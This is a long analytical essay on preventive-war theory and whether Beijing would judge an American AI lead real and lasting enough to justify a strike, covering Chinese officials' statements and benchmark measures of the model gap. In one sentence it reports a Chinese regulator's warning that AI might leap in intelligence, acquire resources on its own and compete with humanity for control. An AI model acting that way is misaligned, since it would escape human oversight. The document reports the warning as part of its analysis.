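# How Beijing could judge whether an American lead in AI is real and lasting

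## What would Chinese leaders have to believe before an American AI lead became a reason to strike?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because its leaders expect it to be weaker later. Historians have found this reasoning behind decisions to go to war over nearly three thousand years, and political scientists have specified fairly precisely when it could make sense. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Several American companies are openly trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work, and some writers claim that a country with sole possession of such systems could impose its will on everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that even if this claim is false, rival governments that come to believe it may be tempted to act while they still can.

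Older writing on the United States and China usually treated China as the rising power. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, for example, discusses the worry that China's economic growth would give the United States a reason to attack. With AI, the United States might be the one to rise suddenly. Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether the rise is real, meaning that it changes military or economic power and not only test scores, and whether it will last long enough for Washington to use it before China catches up.

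China could act preventively by sabotaging American data centres or launching a cyberattack on them. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses this kind of response in its commentary on a scheme for deterring bids for AI dominance. China could also use force over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Why two sides that both want peace might fight

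In *Preventive War*, Levy distinguishes prevention from pre-emption by motive. Leaders pre-empt because they think an attack is imminent and hope to gain by moving first, even though they do not want a war. Leaders who act preventively want war in the short run because they would rather fight now than risk fighting later on worse terms.

Preventive war is puzzling because war is destructive, and a deal could leave both sides better off. Suppose two states quarrel over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won. Each can then expect 30 from war, so any split that gives both more than 30 is better for both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states may still fail to agree on such a split. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve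 that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so its rival may not believe the promises it makes today.

In Fearon's account, preventive war arises from a commitment problem. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears an attack. This can happen even when both states agree on who is rising and by how much, and both want to avoid war, because the stronger state will have every reason to demand more and no higher authority can stop it. If the rising state can reliably hand over some of the sources of its new strength, it may choose to do so to avoid being attacked, and Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" between great powers this way.

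*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) makes the condition more general. The two sides fight when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. The rising side can appease its rival with a series of small concessions if power shifts slowly, but no single concession is large enough if power jumps.

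### Germany in 1914

The standard example is Germany's fear of Russia before the First World War. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told his Austrian counterpart in May 1914 that waiting any longer would reduce their chances. According to *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, Moltke told the German foreign secretary a few weeks later that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Ferguson calls the plan a pre-emptive first strike, but by the definitions above it was prevention, since the danger Moltke described was still years away. Levy adds that German commanders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win against Russia and France together.

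The commitment problem applies here too. Russia might have promised to leave Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, alone in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more assertive Russian policy despite any agreement.

Historians have argued for decades about how much of the war this fear explains. Fritz Fischer held that Germany bore the main responsibility and that its leaders strongly wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. According to a review at H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg reexamined Fischer's documents and found many of his readings overdrawn, though he still accepts, with a qualification, that the war was preventive. Fearon is more doubtful, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis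 that Russia would back down, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to fight Russia while there was time. He concludes that the fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

Fear of a rival's growing strength has not always led to war. According to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, German generals asked for preventive war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and the politicians refused each time. Bismarck, who received the first two requests, compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. Levy, who has spent his career studying the subject, can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough on its own to cause a war. I take that as the base rate for any argument about China and AI.

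Unlike a Chinese planner, Moltke could name a year, and he was worrying about troops and railways, which people can count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that governments will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

### How large a decline, and for how long

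Simple algebra shows what Chinese leaders would need to estimate. Let the disputed prize be worth 1 each year. The declining side would win a war with probability p today and with a lower probability, p′, after the shift. Let c be its yearly loss from war, on the same scale.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c this year and in every later year, since the winner keeps what it wins. If it waits, the best its rival can offer this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rival is stronger and no promise binds it, so the rival will concede only p′ − c, just enough to prevent a war. When the shift ends, the old balance returns and the state gets p − c again. It would get the same in those years if it fought now, so they don't affect the comparison.

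That leaves the years of weakness. A gain next year is worth a bit less than the same gain today, so let D be the number of years the shift lasts after each has had its discount. Fighting is worth (p − c)(1 + D) and waiting is worth 1 + D(p′ − c). Fighting comes out ahead when

D(p − p′) > 1 − p + c

The left side is the size of the decline, p − p′, multiplied by its durability, D. The right side is what the declining state gives up this year by going to war instead of taking the most generous possible offer. If the shift is permanent, this is Fearon's condition with the terms rearranged.

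Suppose, as an invented example, that p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, so the right side is 0.7, and that each year counts for 0.9 of the one before. If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.3, D has to be above 3.5. Four years of weakness add up to about 3.1 and five to about 3.7, so the shift must last at least five years for war to look better than waiting. If the chance falls only to 0.4, D has to be above 7, which takes fifteen years, so halving the decline triples the time it has to last. With these numbers, a two-year shift is never enough, even if it leaves the declining side with no chance of winning.

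Historical cases fit the emphasis on duration. Levy reports that Britain's leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gain in power to be temporary, and that this was the critical reason they chose appeasement over force. They misjudged a good deal, but waiting is sensible for leaders who believe a rival's gain will be brief.

In the case of AI, D is still the number of years that power is altered, which is easy to confuse with the lag between an American model and its Chinese equivalent. An eighteen-month lead could matter for decades if the leader used it to do something irreversible, such as building a weapon that kept the follower from ever recovering. But a ten-year lead in models could shift power very little, in which case p − p′ is close to zero and D hardly matters.

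If the cost of war, c, rises to 0.3, the five years become six and the fifteen become twenty-one. At 0.4, no decline is deep or long enough to justify fighting. (The formula needs a small correction here: once c is larger than p′, the declining side's share in peace is zero and cannot fall further.) If c is larger than p, war is worse than giving up the whole stake without fighting. Between two countries with nuclear weapons, c could easily be that high for almost any ordinary dispute, unless AI itself weakened nuclear deterrence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, contains a debate about that possibility.

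The best objection to this comforting result is that c measures the cost of war relative to the value of what is in dispute. Leaders who think the survival of their state is in dispute will set that value very high, and Patell and Guest say that such leaders could consider even the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking. The bar for a strike is therefore high in a quarrel over trade or influence, but much lower if Beijing expects an American AI monopoly to end Communist Party rule.

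The inequality also makes war easier to justify in one respect. It gives the rising side all the bargaining power, so the declining side gets no share of what war would have destroyed. Powell lets the declining side make the offers and keep that gain from peace. On his assumptions, if war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before war can be the declining side's better choice, so the fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example would never be enough. Both versions also assume that everyone knows how large the shift will be, and models that drop this assumption can give different answers.

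### The chain of beliefs

Nobody in Beijing is going to solve an inequality before deciding on war. But its terms correspond to things a leader would have to believe. Patell and Guest list several doubts that an adversary might have about American AI, and turning these doubts round, with a last belief from Levy's work on the costs of prevention, gives a chain of five:

1. AI can shift power between states on a large scale.
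2. The United States is on course to get that power.
3. The lead will last.
4. Washington would exploit it.
5. Using force now would help, at a bearable cost.

Each belief is needed, and the probability that all of them are true falls quickly as their number grows. If an adviser thought each one 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, all of them together would be about 33 per cent likely. That isn't negligible when the stakes are this high, but it is far below the adviser's confidence in any single belief.

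The relevant evidence for whether AI can shift power is what it does outside the laboratory, in armed forces and in the economy. A shift short of world domination could be enough to prompt a strike. Levy argues that limited shifts can also trigger force, above all when a rival is about to cross a military threshold, and he cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Outside signals should help most in judging whether the United States is on course and whether its lead will last. These signals are new models, chips and electricity, work inside the companies, and how fast Chinese developers match American results.

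Signals of this kind are much weaker evidence of whether Washington would exploit a lead. Patell and Guest give two reasons why even sincere American reassurance might fail: a government's behavior today may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power, and the people in charge can be replaced or change their minds. Fearon's model raises a harder problem, because in it a rising state can threaten its rival without any hostile plan, just by bargaining as strong states do. Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger where there is a lasting rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute. The United States and China have both, so I suspect that many Chinese officials would assume, without checking any indicator, that Washington would exploit a lead.

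The last belief depends mostly on Beijing's view of its own options. Levy stresses how long the target would need to rebuild, because a strike may not be worth the risk if the target could recover within a few years. An AI programme looks hard to set back for long, since a strike can wreck a data centre but the knowledge of how to train a model would survive in many people's heads and on many computers. Levy also points out that a declining state has less motive for war when it has other ways to protect itself, and China has an obvious one in speeding up its own AI programme.

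Researchers who have looked at the whole chain disagree about how worrying it is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and thought a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same theory by Fearon but finds a significant risk, mainly because of the commitment problem. The historical record favours the lower estimate, but it cannot settle the matter because it contains no technology quite like the one the pessimists describe.

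### Three explanations for the same news

Chinese leaders will have to infer p′ and D from product launches, construction sites, export figures and speeches, because they will never observe either directly. Three possible explanations of this evidence matter for a decision about using force.

American AI might be hype, impressive in demonstrations and on tests but with little effect on military or economic power, in which case p − p′ is close to zero. It might be a real lead that China can close, in which case p − p′ is considerable but D is small. Or it might be a real and durable lead, with both terms large. Only the last case satisfies the inequality, and only if c is low enough.

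An indicator here means something observable that is more or less likely depending on which of these explanations is true. Its diagnostic value is how much more likely the observation is under one explanation than under its rivals. For example, a street might be wet in the morning because it rained overnight or because a cleaning lorry went through at dawn. Either would leave the street equally wet, so the wet street has no diagnostic value for choosing between them. Wet roofs would be evidence of rain, because a cleaning lorry doesn't wash roofs.

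The same observation can have high diagnostic value for one question and none for another. Proof that American AI had doubled a weapons factory's output would be strong evidence that the lead was more than hype, but it would not show whether Chinese factories could do the same a year later. A leader who took it as evidence of a durable lead would be giving D a large value based on evidence that bears only on p − p′, which is the mistake that matters most for war.

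## How do Chinese leaders read the American lead now?

In spring 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, held a discussion on AI competition with China. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI hadn't already done more to destabilise relations between the two countries. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American laboratories were promising, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. The panel largely left his question unanswered, according to *China's AI Strategy: Adoption Over AGI* (Rinehart 2025).

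Chinese leaders may not hold all five of the beliefs that would make a strike look sensible. The public evidence consists of speeches, official documents, essays by well-connected academics and remarks by engineers. The people closest to a decision about war are the most guarded, and those who speak freely about the American lead have no say in such a decision.

### Xi's speeches

In April 2025, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. It holds these sessions nearly every month, and Xi chooses the subject. The Politburo had last studied AI in 2018, when he called the technology a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global competition. At the 2025 session, he told officials to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on China's own strength and put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting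 healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

He sounded confident a few months later. In a televised New Year address, he described Chinese AI models as "racing ahead" and praised breakthroughs in domestic chips, as John Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

Xi spoke at greater length in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which brought a giant leap in economic and social development. He also urged countries to keep AI under human control and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", in the wording of ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The second appeal was a veiled complaint about American limits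 on chip exports. Xi added that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not a solo by one country.

The steam engine comparison suggests that Xi accepts the first belief in the chain, that AI can shift power on a large scale. But he did not say how far ahead the United States was or how long its lead would last. A leader who feared a permanent American lead would have good reason to ask Washington to share its technology and drop its export controls, but so would one who expected to catch up in two years and wanted to do it in one. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the speech about how long Xi expects the lead to last. The public line had not visibly changed by autumn. On 4 November 2026, *Building a People's Line of Defence for Cybersecurity in the Intelligent Age* (2026), a column in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, still quoted the questions about thinking machines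 that Xi had put to the conference.

### The security minister's article

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, was more specific in an article published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls the article one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI. In David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen describes AI as the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers.

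Chen lists six risks. He puts political security first, warning that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up social divisions. Some of the other risks, reproduced by the Chinese financial site JRJ in *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks* (2026), concern American power more directly. He cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can now find software flaws in bulk and exploit them automatically. He accuses unnamed countries of using their accumulated advantages in AI theory, model design and computing power to hold others back. He also writes that AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one in the United States and Israel's conflict with Iran.

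Chen evidently thinks that AI can shift military power, and he assumes that the countries ahead are already exploiting their lead. He concedes that the lead exists but doesn't estimate how long it will last. His remedies are domestic. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *China's State Security Minister Chen Yixin Raises Six AI Risks*, he calls for more research on chips and basic theory, shared data and computing networks, and closer monitoring of where AI is heading. These measures suggest that he expects competition to continue, although a minister wouldn't propose hostile measures such as sabotaging data centres in a magazine article even if he were considering them.

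There are two reasons to discount what Chen writes. His ministry hunts spies, so it has an interest in describing threats, whatever he privately thinks about American models. His article also came out eleven days before a planned summit between Xi and Donald Trump, where AI was expected to come up. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read it as a red line for those talks, according to World Journal's *China's State Security Minister Warns AI May Become a Foreign Force Threatening Party Rule*. He thought Beijing was telling foreign rivals and its own companies that it would not trade political security for an agreement on AI safety.

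Chen's use of two commercial products as evidence of a foreign threat fits an older pattern. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A Chinese officer might therefore read a company's boast as evidence of American military capability, even if an American official might dismiss it as marketing. But Xiao studied military researchers, who may be quicker than Politburo members to see the state behind American technology.

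Official reactions to American warnings show similar suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Mythos, argued in an essay that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. He also wanted tighter chip controls on China. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a Cold War manual for containing China, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering", the Wall Street Journal reported in an article that Mint (2026) republished.

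The same article has better evidence of what officials believe. When Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August one of them, Z.ai, said that it had. A government that thought American AI was mostly hype would be very unlikely to react this way, so this is decent evidence that officials take at least the cyber abilities of American models seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how long they expect the lead to last, because pushing companies to catch up takes little effort and makes sense whether they expect a short lead or a long one.

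### What Chinese engineers think

Engineers who build China's models know the technical gap better than any minister. Several of them met in Beijing in January 2026 and discussed how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance below 20 per cent and called even 20 per cent very optimistic. He said that American companies were devoting large amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese companies had little to spare. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, thought the gap might be widening.

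Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful about China's ability to replicate Western technology. He said China had repeatedly shown that it could do this very quickly and sometimes improve on the original, and Liu reports that he gave electric vehicles as an example. He was less sure that China could pioneer a new approach, because it had plenty of talent but too few people willing to take risks.

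Lin's figure is for the chance of overtaking, so it doesn't show how long the lag is or whether it is growing. A follower that stayed three months behind for five years would never overtake the leader, but a lag that short would hardly matter militarily. Lin's pessimism fits both that case and one in which the gap grows every year. Tang's remark is more worrying for Beijing because it concerns the direction of the gap.

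The speakers also had something to gain. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Trump had approved the sale of these chips, but the Chinese government was hesitating because it also wanted companies to rely on domestic suppliers. A company that wants permission to buy foreign chips has an incentive to say that it will fall behind without them.

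The hesitation may be better evidence of leaders' beliefs than the engineers' remarks are. If Xi had expected the United States to gain a decisive and lasting advantage within a few years, he would presumably have wanted every good chip that Washington was willing to sell. Instead, his government weighed the chips against self-reliance and gave several companies conditional approval for limited purchases. This suggests at best that the leaders think they have time, since they could also have acted this way because they regard dependence on American suppliers as the more lasting danger.

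Later judgements were somewhat more optimistic. In August 2026 Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, argued in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* that the gap was narrowing, citing the new Chinese model Kimi K3. She added that its developers admitted in their technical report that it still trailed the strongest American systems. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal in September that they were months or more behind. Leaders who listen to their own experts will therefore have heard that the American lead is real, but the experts disagree about whether it is growing.

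### Does Beijing take AGI seriously?

Chinese leaders' views on AGI would affect how they interpret American progress. A leader who thinks AGI decides which country dominates the century will watch the best American models closely, while one who thinks power comes from using ordinary AI in factories and offices will see a new American model as just another product.

Researchers who favour the second picture can point to "AI Plus", a plan published by the State Council, China's cabinet, in August 2025. Its headline targets are for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, Jim VandeHei (2026) describes this more loosely as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. He also notes that AI appears 52 times in the five-year plan China released in March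 2026, about five times as often as in the previous plan.

Officials' careers can depend on meeting such targets, which makes the plan better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a speech. It is less clear what the numbers measure. AI adoption in major Chinese industries had reportedly already passed 80 per cent by July 2026, according to The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026). But a factory that uses a chatbot to draft emails and one that has rebuilt its production line around AI could both count as adopters. Even an accurate measure of Chinese adoption would not show what Xi thinks of the American lead.

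Rinehart argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about adopting AI than about AGI. He relies on the April 2025 Politburo session, where the official summary stressed applications, and on the 2024 annual meeting of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Some delegates had called for an all-out push for AGI in 2023, but by 2024 most considered AGI a distant goal with little bearing on China's economic problems. However, the legislature has little independent power, and it met well before DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released a model close to the American frontier in January 2025.

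Matthew Johnson reaches the opposite conclusion in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025. He traces Beijing's interest in AGI to the 2017 national AI plan, which made AI that generalises across tasks a research goal. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed an institute devoted to "general artificial intelligence". The city promised in 2023 to explore new paths towards AGI, and Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in April 2025. Johnson thinks that AI Plus then made general models part of national planning, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He argues that frontier research and broad adoption support each other, so Beijing's interest in adoption is not evidence that it is indifferent to AGI.

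Johnson is persuasive on that last point, and Cai makes a similar one. Johnson's evidence that leaders have embraced AGI in the strong sense is weaker. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018 and treats the 2025 session as a tacit endorsement. Some of the local programmes he cites were competitions to find applications for "general AI", which could mean little more than finding uses for large language models. Several of the AI Plus provisions he quotes are about devices, agents and business models, which a government could want without expecting machines to match people at most tasks.

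Rinehart and Johnson also draw on the same Politburo session. Rinehart emphasises Xi's instruction to put applications first, while Johnson emphasises Xi's call to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. Xi said both, so the session doesn't show which reading is right.

Some Chinese institutions take very advanced AI seriously. In 2025 the internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own and compete with humanity for control. According to Mint, Tang told Z.ai's staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. But a regulator's worst-case warning and a company's ambition do not show that the Politburo plans around AGI.

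Even if Johnson is right that the Party now views general intelligence as attainable as well as necessary, this supports the case for preventive war less than one might expect. Leaders who expect China to build its own AGI may fear a period of American advantage, but they have less reason to think it will last. They might hold the first belief in the chain more firmly while doubting the third.

### A bubble, or a lead that doesn't matter

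Some Chinese academics argue that the American lead is less threatening than it looks. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University compares the American search for superintelligence to the Daoist pursuit of immortality. He writes in *China's AI Strategy: Encircling the Cities From the Countryside* that Americans believe a large model will one day have a sudden moment of enlightenment and become god-like. He likens the investment boom to the dot-com bubble, because most of the companies apart from Nvidia have weak profits and inflated valuations. If the bubble bursts, part of the American lead might disappear without China doing anything. In September 2025, he thought the balance still slightly favoured the United States.

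Di knows the theory that worries Western scholars of preventive war. He says Americans hope that a superintelligent system could deliver a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for one civilisation crushing another with superior technology. He says they also fear that China might build such a system first. But his own advice is to subsidise exports of Chinese AI and win over developing countries.

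Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is more alarmed about what Washington wants. In an essay translated by Sinification as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he writes that the United States seeks indisputable dominance and hopes to make AI a new kind of colonial tool. Yet he thinks China needs only rough parity and should aim to keep pace in the most urgent areas. He sees China as weak at original breakthroughs but strong at turning them into products on a large scale, so he thinks it should play to that strength and avoid trying to do everything alone.

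Huang therefore accepts the fourth belief, that Washington would exploit a lead, without concluding that China is heading for a disastrous decline. If rough parity is enough, an American lead of some months leaves p − p′ small. His argument depends on China being better at applying AI. But *Global AI Governance and China's Approach*, an undated draft by Alibaba and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, puts the United States ahead in industrial application as well as technology, and warns that AI may change the balance of power between states.

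It is hard to know how much these arguments matter in the Politburo. Di's translators note his frequent contacts with the foreign ministry, the main planning agency and the industry ministry, so officials have probably heard his arguments. Huang's biography shows no comparable access. Both were also writing for publication, where expressing confidence in China's chosen path is safer than predicting that it will lose.

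### How news of the lead reaches the top

Xi learns about American AI through other people. The ministry of state security collects secrets, the industry ministry hears from companies, and academics like Di talk to several ministries at once. Party research institutes summarize foreign debates for officials, and all the Politburo's members hear a summary together at its study sessions.

At every step, someone can adjust the news. After Xi has told the country that its models are racing ahead, an official responsible for those models won't be eager to report that they are falling behind. The security services also police pessimism in other fields, including the economy. Cowhig titled one of his 2024 translations "PRC State Security — No Trash Talking the PRC Economy!" Other officials gain money and authority from alarming news about America. Xi could therefore receive reports that overstate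 American hostility and understate the American lead. Understating the lead may keep him calm for a while, but if he then learns the truth all at once, a gradual shift in power will look sudden to him, and sudden shifts are the dangerous kind in Powell's model.

The filter is not complete. At the January meeting, engineers bluntly told a public audience that China was unlikely to overtake the United States, and newspapers around the world reported it. Xi could hardly have been shielded from that opinion if he wanted to hear it.

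Even accurate reports may not sway a leader. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how political leaders and intelligence services judged an opponent's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration facing it in the Gorbachev years. The intelligence services judged intentions mostly by the opponent's military forces, which they had the staff and methods to count. Leaders paid more attention to evidence they found vivid, above all their impressions from personal meetings, and to evidence that fitted their existing theories.

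Neville Chamberlain, for example, came away from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 thinking he could rely on Hitler's word. Carter's view of Moscow hardened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, although his intelligence agencies had been reporting the Soviet military build-up for years. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev through their summits while many American analysts were still pointing to Soviet military strength.

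Yarhi-Milo studied judgements of intentions, and the leaders she studied all headed democracies, so applying her finding to Xi and a lead in technology is a stretch. If it does apply, Chinese intelligence analysts will mostly count chips, data centres and contracts, while Xi will respond to vivid events. A frightening demonstration by an American model or a conversation with Trump could then affect him more than a year of construction reports. The timing of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI is at least consistent with this. It was the Politburo's first on the subject in nearly seven years, and it came about three months after DeepSeek's success.

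### What outsiders cannot know

Nobody outside a small circle in Beijing knows what the Politburo believes about the American lead. The Party publishes summaries of Politburo meetings to instruct officials, but keeps the discussions secret. Outsiders don't know whether anyone has given Xi an estimate of how far China is behind, whether he believes AGI is possible within a decade, or whether the military has studied what an attack on American computing power would achieve. They also don't know whether Politburo members disagree, or whether a member who disagreed would tell Xi.

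There is fair public evidence that Chinese officials think AI can shift power and that they expect Washington to use its advantages against China. There is little evidence that they expect the American lead to last, since most of what they say and do would make sense for a government trying to catch up. But their silence about a permanent lead is weak evidence that nobody fears one, because admitting the fear would embarrass the Party at home and weaken its position in negotiations. If Xi came to believe the lead would last, outsiders would probably first notice a change in China's actions, such as a sudden willingness to buy every American chip it could, and would have to guess at the reason.

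## What do new models and test scores reveal?

New models are the most public evidence that Beijing has about the American lead. An American or Chinese company releases one every few weeks, and its scores are public within days, but they are hard to interpret. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. A week later the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which put the same model well behind the best American ones at hacking. Both accounts reported the scores correctly, but Axios relied mainly on rankings based on users' votes, while the two governments tested whether the model could break into software.

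### Measuring the gap

The simplest method is to compare two models on one test, but the gap between them can vary widely from test to test. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, they scored 44 and 78.

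Evaluators get round this by combining many tests into an index. CAISI borrows its method from exam research and treats models as students. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and then expresses ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task about 14 times as high.

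Under the formula, the same difference in ability produces a larger or smaller gap in scores depending on how hard the task is, which is why single tests disagree so much. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 points. If DeepSeek's model solves a hard task only 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61 per cent of the time, a gap of 51 points. If DeepSeek's model solves an easy task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8 per cent of the time, a gap of about 3 points.

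The best-known index is the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. In its data of 1 September 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 and Kimi K3 scored 157.3.

The evaluation site Arena ranks models by showing people answers from two models and asking which they prefer. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, although it is nearly four points behind Sol on Epoch's index. Users can easily like two models' answers equally even when one model is much better at long technical jobs.

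A lag in months is the time since an American model first did as well as the Chinese one. Two models almost never have exactly the same score, so "as well" has to be defined. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: use the American model with the nearest score above the Chinese one, use the one with the nearest score below, or fit a trend line through all the releases. The choice can matter a lot. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 one month earlier, and o1-mini had scored 136.6 four months earlier. R1 was therefore one month behind by the first method, four by the second, and about two by Epoch's trend line.

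The American frontier, as measured by Epoch, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At 14 or 15 points a year, the five-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 equals roughly four months of progress.

### "Around 3 percent"

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the best Chinese models were "around 3 percent" behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports its June figure as 6 percent. China Daily links the latest fall to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model released in September.

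Neither article explains how Bloomberg calculates the percentage. TNW mentions Chinese successes on LiveBench, a public ranking, but doesn't connect them to the calculation. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a much smaller gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, published a month before Bloomberg's 9 per cent for May. The gap is unlikely to have more than tripled in that time, so the two organisations were probably measuring different things.

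A gap of 3 per cent can mean a lag of months. K3 scores five points below Fable 5, which is 3.2 per cent of Fable 5's score and about four months of progress. The percentage looks tiny because Epoch's scale has no natural zero. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have picked other numbers. If it subtracted 100 from every score, K3 would be 8 per cent behind, and its lag would still be about four months. On the existing scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, is only 22 per cent below a model released more than three years later.

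China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months but gives no method.

### What the evaluators found

DeepSeek's own report presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to American models about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, so there is no reason to think the company invented its scores. DeepSeek chose tests on which its model did well, whereas CAISI committed to a list of tests before seeing the results.

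A Chinese official who suspects an American agency of choosing tests that flatter American companies can compare its result with two others. Epoch's index also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, and the UK AI Security Institute, looking only at cyber tasks, placed it between GPT-5 and a model from November 2025. The three evaluators used different tests and got similar results, which differ from the developer's own estimate.

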